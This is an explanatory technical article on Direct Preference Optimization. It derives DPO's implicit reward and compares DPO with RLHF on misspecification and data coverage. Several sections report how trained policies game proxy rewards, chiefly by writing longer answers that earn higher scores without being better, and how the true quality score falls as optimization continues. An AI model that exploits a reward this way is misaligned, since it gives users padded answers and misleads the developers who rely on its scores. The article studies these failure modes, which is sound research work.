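# Direct Preference Optimization as an implicit reward model, and why it is prone to length exploitation

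## How language models are trained on preferences between answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Someone reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards that answer and away from the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. RLHF first trains a separate network, the reward model, to score answers, and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but comparing the trained language model with the model it started from still gives a score for every possible answer. This score is the implicit reward, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your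 Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Models trained with DPO also tend to write long answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that these models' answers were much longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data, even though the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Both the hidden reward and the extra length come from parts of RLHF that DPO kept.

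### Tokens, policies and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, define as the basic units that tokenization produces. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats the step until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

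π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y an answer of T tokens. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give about two in ten billion. Such a number is informative mainly when compared with the probability that another model assigns to the same answer, so most of the formulas below use the ratio of the two.

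The policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here, a complete answer counts as one action. The length of an answer depends on how soon the end token becomes likely, so any training that changes the policy can also change the length.

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pre-trained model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by applying the same next-token training to prompts paired with good answers. For InstructGPT,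 OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with demonstrations written by hired labellers. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then usually serves as the reference model, written π_ref, and later stages measure how far the model being trained, called the policy, has moved from it.

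### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Developers moved from demonstrations to comparisons largely because recognising a good answer takes less effort than writing one. A comparison also includes an answer the model should avoid. The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

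These labels are noisy. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model of their choices therefore has to deal in probabilities, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number, and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference:

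P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A reward difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the better-scoring answer, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. (The 73% here is unrelated to the agreement rate above. Two labellers who each pick the better answer 73% of the time agree on only about 61% of pairs.)

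Because only differences between rewards count, adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. Adding a different constant for each prompt also changes nothing, since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

The Bradley-Terry model makes a strong assumption, because it reduces a labeller's reasons to one number per answer and treats all labellers as if they shared the same rewards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes later methods that drop the assumption of shared rewards, since fitting a single set of preferences can favour the majority's taste over everyone else's. For length, the reduction to one number matters more. A preference pair records which answer the labeller chose, but not why. If labellers lean towards longer answers for any reason, good or bad, the rewards that best fit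 their choices will be higher for longer answers, and the model has no separate term for that part of the preference.

### The three stages of RLHF

The standard pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning, as above. Next comes the explicit reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one score. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which would give probabilities for the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimises the following loss over the preference pairs:

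loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the network scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. With equal scores it is 0.69, and with the order reversed by 1 point it is 1.31. Minimising the loss therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and pairs that the network still ranks wrongly have the most effect. The resulting scores are useful but far from exact. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their labellers. The models predicted those labellers' choices 72% of the time, and the choices of labellers left out of the training 70% of the time.

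The last stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The policy generates answers to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores each complete answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). What it maximises is the reward minus a penalty for straying from the reference model:

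maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset and answers from the policy. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it becomes large when the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model almost never produces. If only two answers exist and the reference model gives each of them 50%, a policy that gives them 90% and 10% has a KL divergence of about 0.37.

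The setting β controls how strongly the objective penalises that movement. For the same two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, the policy that maximises the objective gives the better answer a probability of only 62% at β = 2, 88% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to where it began, while a small β lets it move almost freely towards higher reward.

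Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. Without it, the policy may drift away from the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. With the penalty, the pipeline worked well enough that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the older GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Over-optimization and length

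A reward model is a proxy for what people want, so a policy can raise its score without getting better at what people want. Over-optimization occurs when optimizing the proxy further makes the true objective worse. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the task it was trained on, whereas an over-optimized policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores are an imperfect measure of what people want.

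Practitioners had often seen overoptimization before anyone measured it carefully, mainly because measuring it requires an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

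The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the experiment. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and every further step away from the starting model costs true quality. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, which puts the peak further out and higher up. More preference data helped as well, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance.

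Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, like the one in the pipeline described above, did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like stopping the training early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings, so it does not show that the penalty is useless in general. Still, it suggests that a larger β may limit the damage only by limiting how far the policy is optimized.

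Length was already one of their examples. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy fitted to those data may score longer answers higher without limit, even when more text no longer helps. If informative answers merely happen to be longer, the proxy may reward length itself, and a policy optimized against it will produce more words but no more information. They add in a footnote that they had seen optimized policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better.

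Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. It can occur in the labels, in a reward, or in the judgments of a person or language model comparing finished models. Length exploitation occurs when a trained policy raises its reward by writing longer answers without making them better.

Length bias in the labels and length exploitation by the policy can each occur without the other being obvious. Labels may clearly favour longer answers, yet the policy's answers may stay about the same length if β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. Exploitation can also occur when the labellers don't favour length themselves. In the example of the informative answers, they preferred information, and the bias entered only when the reward model learned to use length as a substitute for it. Longer output doesn't prove exploitation either, because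 some questions need longer answers than the reference model would have given. Evidence for exploitation has to show both that the answers became longer and that the added length didn't improve them.

Park and colleagues note that in RLHF-trained models, answer length grows by far more than the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers. A policy that simply matched the preferred answers would not behave like this, so the labels cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment with the gold reward model cannot show the effect of biased labels, because its labels are true by construction. Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between what labellers choose and what people really want as a further source of over-optimization that their set-up leaves out.

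### What DPO removed

RLHF in this form is laborious because it involves training several language models and generating fresh text from the policy throughout the last stage. The DPO paper, which appeared in May 2023, reduced the pipeline to supervised fine-tuning followed by one further stage. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using a loss of the same shape as the reward model's, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Adoption took some months. By Lambert's account, the first influential models trained this way, among them Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, came only after their developers found that the method needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller steps during training.

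Like RLHF, DPO needs preference pairs and a reference model, and it relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. It aims to maximise the same objective, with the same β, but without reinforcement learning. In standard DPO, the policy doesn't generate answers during training or receive scores for them. It learns from a fixed set of pairs that people or other models have already judged.

DPO makes long answers harder to diagnose because it has no separate reward network to inspect. Gao and colleagues could plot a proxy score against a gold score because their proxy was a separate network, which they could inspect before and after the policy trained against it. Park and colleagues observe that under DPO, over-optimization is harder even to define. A similar comparison for DPO has to start from the reward implicit in the policy.

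## How DPO turns the policy into a reward model

In RLHF, developers first train a reward model and then search for the policy that earns the highest reward after a KL penalty. For any reward, a short formula gives this best policy. The formula can also be inverted to give, for any policy, a reward under which that policy would be the best one. In DPO, Rafailov and colleagues put the inverted formula into the loss that normally trains a reward model. Minimising that loss trains the language model directly, so no separate search is needed.

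### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x and any reward r. Both parts of the RLHF objective are averages over answers that the policy generates, so they fit into a single average:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. Since r/β is the same as log exp(r/β), everything can then go inside one logarithm:

minimise over π: E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

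This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression it is divided by. The obstacle is that the values of that expression do not add up to 1 over all answers, as probabilities must. Their sum is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, not on the policy. The KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions are identical, so the minimum is at π = π*. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work.

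The optimal policy therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales them to sum to 1. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e^(1/β) times its value under the reference model. This factor is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Solving for the reward

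Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every answer to the prompt.

A case with only three possible answers shows how the pieces fit together. The table uses β = 0.5.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
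|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 1.478 | 0.649 | 0.588 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.220 | −0.412 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.132 | −0.412 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.278, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. A's original reward is 1, but its implicit reward is 0.588, because every implicit reward is lower than the original by β log Z, which is 0.412 here. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the differences between rewards, so A still scores exactly 1 more than B.

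B and C have the same reward, but the optimal policy gives B more probability because the reference model did. The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from its value under the reference model, regardless of how high it is now.

The penalty also explains why the optimal policy does not put all its probability on A. A policy that always answered A would get a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 5, or about 0.805. Its total of 0.195 is slightly lower than the unchanged reference model's 0.2. The optimal policy reaches 0.412.

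### From the reward to a loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers exactly 100 tokens long. Training therefore couldn't use the reward formula if it needed the reward itself.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, training needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is identical for both answers, so subtraction removes it:

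r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

In the example, A's reward exceeds B's by 0.588 + 0.412 = 1, so a labeller has a 73% chance of preferring A. Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation occurs when labellers rank more than two answers.

Up to here π* is the optimum for a reward that somebody already has. DPO now replaces it with a policy that training can adjust, π_θ, where θ stands for the parameters of the network. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising the following loss over the preference pairs:

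loss = −log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The implicit reward of the policy in training is r̂(x, y) = β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The DPO loss for a pair is then −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), the same loss that trains an explicit reward model, except that the scores are computed from the policy and the reference model. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. Because the reference model is frozen, its log-probabilities can be computed once, before training begins.

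The reward gap that minimizes the DPO loss depends on how often labellers prefer one response to the other. If they choose response A over response B in 73% of comparisons, the average loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is about 1 higher than B's. If every recorded comparison favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. This is common because preference datasets often contain only one label for each pair. An explicit reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem because its loss has the same form.

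### What each update does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which training changes the parameters. For DPO it is

gradient = −β · E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))]

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the parameters. Training moves against the gradient. The bracket on the right therefore pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up relative to the rejected answer's, and the factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) sets how hard it pushes.

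That factor is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong outcome. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 when the chosen answer leads by 1 and to 0.05 when it leads by 3, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. If the rejected answer leads by 3, the weight is 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting.

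β determines how far the policy must move before the weight falls. With β = 0.1, a lead of 3 in implicit reward means that the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion. A small β thus lets the same pairs go on pushing the policy for much longer.

The loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. The pair does not record why the labeller preferred one answer, so if the chosen answer is both clearer and longer, the update makes that whole text more likely relative to the shorter one.

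### Theorem 1 and its equivalence classes

Replacing a free score with a log ratio might seem to restrict which preferences the method can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

As the previous section noted, rewards that differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) appears in both the numerator of π* and Z(x), and so cancels. The final policy therefore does not depend on which of these rewards training finds.

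By Theorem 1, if β is positive and the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this reward. Only one reward in the class has this form. If two did, their policies would satisfy π′(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β), and since each policy's probabilities must add to 1, f(x) would be zero. In the three-answer example, the rewards (1, 0, 0) and (5, 4, 4) belong to the same class, and both give the implicit rewards (0.588, −0.412, −0.412).

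On this basis, Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as training a model "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". The phrase is accurate about rewards, since any set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can describe corresponds to some implicit reward. But the policy in the theorem is an arbitrary distribution over answers, which a particular neural network may not be able to produce. The theorem also does not establish whether a limited set of pairs is enough to find that policy.

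It also does not distinguish good rewards from bad ones. A reward that increases with length belongs to an equivalence class like any other, and its optimal policy produces longer responses. If that reward best fits the labels, DPO with a perfectly flexible policy and unlimited data would find that policy.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. The model had to continue the opening two to eight tokens of a film review so that the review was positive, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters, on film reviews. They then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier's scores to form all six preference pairs from each set.

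The comparison covered 22 training runs across several methods, with varying limits on how far the model could move from the reference model. The DPO runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Average reward and KL divergence from the reference model were measured together every 100 steps, because a method can raise its reward by moving further away. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against PPO trained directly on the classifier scores used to measure reward.

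Errors in a learned reward model cannot explain that last result, because those PPO runs did not use one. Both methods had the same objective, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO's training signal is noisier. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward reduces the noise without changing the optimum. DPO's implicit reward includes that subtraction automatically, whereas PPO has to estimate something like it with an additional network, which can be hard to train.

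The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human preferences between summaries. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones, following a prompt that asked for both conciseness and coverage. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At high temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's results could drop to the level of the base model, while DPO's held up much better. In a separate test, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

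DPO also did better than PPO on news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training. It won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, while PPO won 26%. On a dialogue task, DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the preferred answers in the dataset. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

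These results made DPO attractive but did not settle whether it is better than PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two on dialogue and programming tasks, and PPO did better on all of them. They attributed PPO's improvement to larger batches, rescaling the training signal, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. The 2023 ranking therefore depended partly on how well each group had tuned PPO. PPO's consistent lead is also puzzling, because two methods with the same optimum should not differ so consistently once both are well tuned.

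### When the policy cannot express the reward

One explanation starts from the derivation, in which π* is the best of all possible distributions over answers. No language model can represent all of these distributions. Even a very large network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses DPO under this limit. Each setting of the network's parameters produces one implicit reward, so DPO can only choose from a restricted set of rewards. Minimising the DPO loss selects the reward in that set whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by a KL divergence that weights each pair of answers by how often it occurs in the data. If the true reward is in the set, DPO finds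 it and returns the RLHF optimum. Otherwise the estimator is misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting matches the process that produced the data, and the outcome depends on which comparisons people collected.

In one example, three answers have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so raising the implicit reward of answer 1 always lowers that of answer 2.

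Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. Labellers prefer answer 1 in 73% of them, so the loss is lowest near βθ = 1. With β = 10, the three probabilities become about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. The best answer becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead give θ ≈ −0.05 and raise the average reward to about 1.02. DPO gives the same θ if nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 2.

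The imbalance does not have to be extreme. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 shows that DPO starts to move in the wrong direction once comparisons between answers 1 and 3 outnumber each of the other two kinds by about 3.6 to 1. More data of the same kind would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited data and exact minimisation of the loss.

The one-parameter example proves that the failure is possible, but it is much simpler than a language model and does not show how often the failure happens in practice. The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large β, when the policy stays close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

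Gopalan and colleagues also propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every answer in the dataset. A penalty keeps these numbers to values that would not change the policy RLHF chooses. In the example, the true rewards (1, 2, 0) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which it cannot. The second part favours answers 1 and 2 equally, so it does not affect the choice of θ near the starting point. Once the added numbers account for that part, the rest of the loss leads to the right policy.

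Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 25% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. After training on a general preference dataset, it scored 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. When trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions and tested on held-out ones, it reached 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. These gains are consistent with the diagnosis of misspecification but don't prove it, since extra numbers attached to individual answers might also help by absorbing noise in the labels.

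### When a separate reward model helps

The comparison with RLHF above assumed an accurate reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop that assumption and ask which method does better when either model may be too limited. They measure success by the RLHF objective itself, with the true reward in place of the learned one. With unlimited data and exact optimization, they obtain the following results:

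| What the two models can express | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The reward model can express the true reward, and the policy can express the optimum | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Only the reward model is flexible enough | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| Only the policy is flexible enough | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| Neither is flexible enough | Either can win, but they tie if both can express the same rewards |

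Misspecification can also favor DPO, because a poor reward model makes RLHF optimize the wrong objective, while DPO does not train a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues explain the original sentiment result this way, noting that its reward model was trained from GPT-2-large for only three epochs. This may explain the PPO runs with a learned reward, but not those that used the classifier directly.

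They argue that the policy's task is harder in practice because a reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas the policy has to include the expected effect of later text in the probability of each token. This matters most when data are scarce. In an artificial task with two-token answers, they let the reward depend on only k of d possible features. With n preference pairs, a reward model that exploits this simplicity has an error on the order of k · log(d)/n, while DPO's error is on the order of d/n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, ignoring constants, these errors are 69/n and 1,000/n.

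Their experiments with GPT-2-large supported the same conclusion. They trained explicit reward models and DPO models on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs about the safety and quality of answers, and the explicit models did better relative to the DPO models as the number of pairs shrank. In further runs, they froze parts of either the policy or the reward model to limit what it could learn, and the method that did better changed as the theory predicts. Those runs used a version of DPO that collects new pairs from the policy during training. They acknowledge that the models were small by current standards.

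Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, come closest to defending the original equivalence. They prove that RLHF and DPO return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and the policy can represent DPO's optimum. They also point out that a reward model cannot contain more information about preferences than the pairs that trained it. In the one-parameter example, a reward model restricted to scores of the form (βθ, −βθ, 0) would make the same mistake as DPO. RLHF does better there only because its reward model can assign scores that the policy cannot represent.

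Swamy and colleagues nevertheless accept that methods which train on fresh answers usually beat DPO on a fixed dataset. They attribute this to tasks in which judging an answer is simpler than writing one. In these tasks, a reward model can learn the simple rule for judging from the preference pairs, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best under some simple rule. On this account, DPO could in principle find the same policy, but it has to search many more candidates with the same data. This is still a hypothesis, which they describe as the explanation with the least evidence against it.

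### When the data do not cover the answers

A policy can learn only from the answers in its data, even if it is flexible enough to express any reward. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a condition on coverage, assuming that the answers in the dataset come from the reference model. DPO is guaranteed to find the optimum only if there is some limit C such that no policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference model does. RLHF needs such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

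The difference comes from how the two methods handle the KL penalty. RLHF can measure this penalty on answers the policy generates during training, whereas DPO has only fixed preference pairs. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. Song and colleagues prove that a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises that divergence.

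The condition on C is very hard to meet for long answers. If the reference model gives a hundred-token answer a probability of two in ten billion, as in the earlier calculation, a policy that always gave this answer would make it five billion times as likely. Good coverage is also not sufficient. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, C is only 3, but DPO still reverses the order of the two best answers.

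Song and colleagues tested their explanation with HyPO, a method that keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new answers from the policy, which requires no further labels. On the Reddit summaries, HyPO won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than DPO did and stayed closer to the reference model. This result supports the coverage argument, because the penalty measures divergence from the reference model on the policy's own answers, which DPO's fixed pairs leave out.

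### When the reference model favours the worse answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives every chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer.

In the three-answer example from the derivation, the reference model makes B 2.5 times as likely as A, although A has the higher reward. At β = 0.5, the reward multiplies A's probability relative to B's by 7.4, which puts A ahead. At β = 2, the factor is only 1.6, and the optimal policy assigns A a probability of about 0.29 and B about 0.44. The policy therefore produces B more often, even though A's implicit reward is still exactly 1 higher than B's.

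Yang and colleagues are right that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected answer, because the loss depends on the change from the reference model. But this does not show that DPO and RLHF have different optima here. The RLHF optimum gives A a probability of 0.29 and B a probability of 0.44. If labellers choose A over B 73% of the time, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest when the two probabilities have the same ratio.

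Their proof that the condition is necessary assumes that every recorded comparison of a pair goes the same way. In that case, widening the gap between the two answers always lowers the DPO loss, whichever answer the reference model favours. The disagreement with RLHF in the proof therefore comes from the one-sided labels. Their proposed method adds a margin to the loss, so that the chosen answer must become more likely than the rejected one, not merely gain on it. That goal may be sensible, but it differs from the original RLHF objective, under which the rejected answer may remain more likely when the penalty for leaving the reference model is high.

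## What the implicit reward measures and how well it ranks answers

A model trained with DPO can score any answer, including one that a person or another model wrote. Scoring takes one forward pass through the trained policy and one through the reference model, and neither has to generate text. Each model gives a probability for each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Summing the logarithms of these probabilities gives a total for each model. Subtracting the reference model's total from the policy's and multiplying the difference by β gives the score.

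The score leaves out β log Z(x), so it can only be used to compare answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

The probability of an answer is a product over tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

r̂(x, y) = Σ_t β · log(π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t))

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. A token adds to the score if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and subtracts from it otherwise. The table uses invented numbers for the answer "Jupiter, by far." to a question about the largest planet, with β = 0.5.

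| Token | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.470 | 0.235 |
| , | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| by | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.693 | −0.347 |
| far | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.288 | −0.144 |
| (end) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.091. Suppose the reference model gives a full stop after "Jupiter" a probability of 0.6, the policy gives it 0.4, and the end token is again unchanged. The shorter answer, "Jupiter.", then scores 0.032, slightly less than the longer one. If the policy had given "by" a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.05, the longer answer would have scored −0.164, below the shorter one.

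When the reference model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1 for every answer, which leaves only the policy's log-probability as the score. No token has a probability above 1, so each extra token can lower this score but never raise it. This shortcut therefore favours short answers, whether or not people prefer them.

### A value for every token

The original derivation treats a complete answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO again with each token as a separate action. The state is the text so far, and choosing a token appends it to that text. Their derivation uses the value V of a state, which is the highest total reward a policy can expect from that point on, after the KL penalty. For the optimal policy, the score of a token is then

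β · log(π*(token) / π_ref(token)) = reward for the token + V(text after it) − V(text before it)

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and a single token determines whether it is correct. The reference model picks the right token half the time, and β is 0.5. Before that token, the value is 0.717. The right token raises it to 1 and scores 0.283, while the wrong one lowers it to 0 and scores −0.717. All later tokens score zero because the outcome is settled. The token scores can therefore show where the answer went right or wrong, even if the reward arrives only at the end.

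Adding up the scores cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value plays the same role as β log Z(x). The paper's title refers to the Q-function, which in reinforcement learning gives the total future reward for taking a particular action in a particular state. Rafailov and colleagues show that a language model's logits, the raw numbers from which it computes next-token probabilities, form the optimal Q-function for some reward. This is true of any language model, whether or not it was trained on preferences. DPO adjusts the logits until the corresponding reward fits the labels.

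However, the preferences do not determine how the reward is divided among tokens, and the log ratios are one convenient division among many. Adding any quantity to the reward for reaching a state and subtracting the same quantity from the reward for leaving it does not change the optimal policy or the predicted preferences.

Token scores can still be informative. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the Reddit summaries. One post was about a job applicant who had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed a correct summary to say the offer was 250,000 for a management position. The token scores changed mainly at the two errors, even though the training labels applied only to whole summaries. The researchers describe this as qualitative evidence and call for larger studies.

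A second test used beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. If DPO has learned a value function, searching for probable text under the policy is also a search for high reward after the penalty. Keeping five candidates improved win rates against the preferred human summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer summaries. Rafailov and colleagues took this as a sign of over-optimization.

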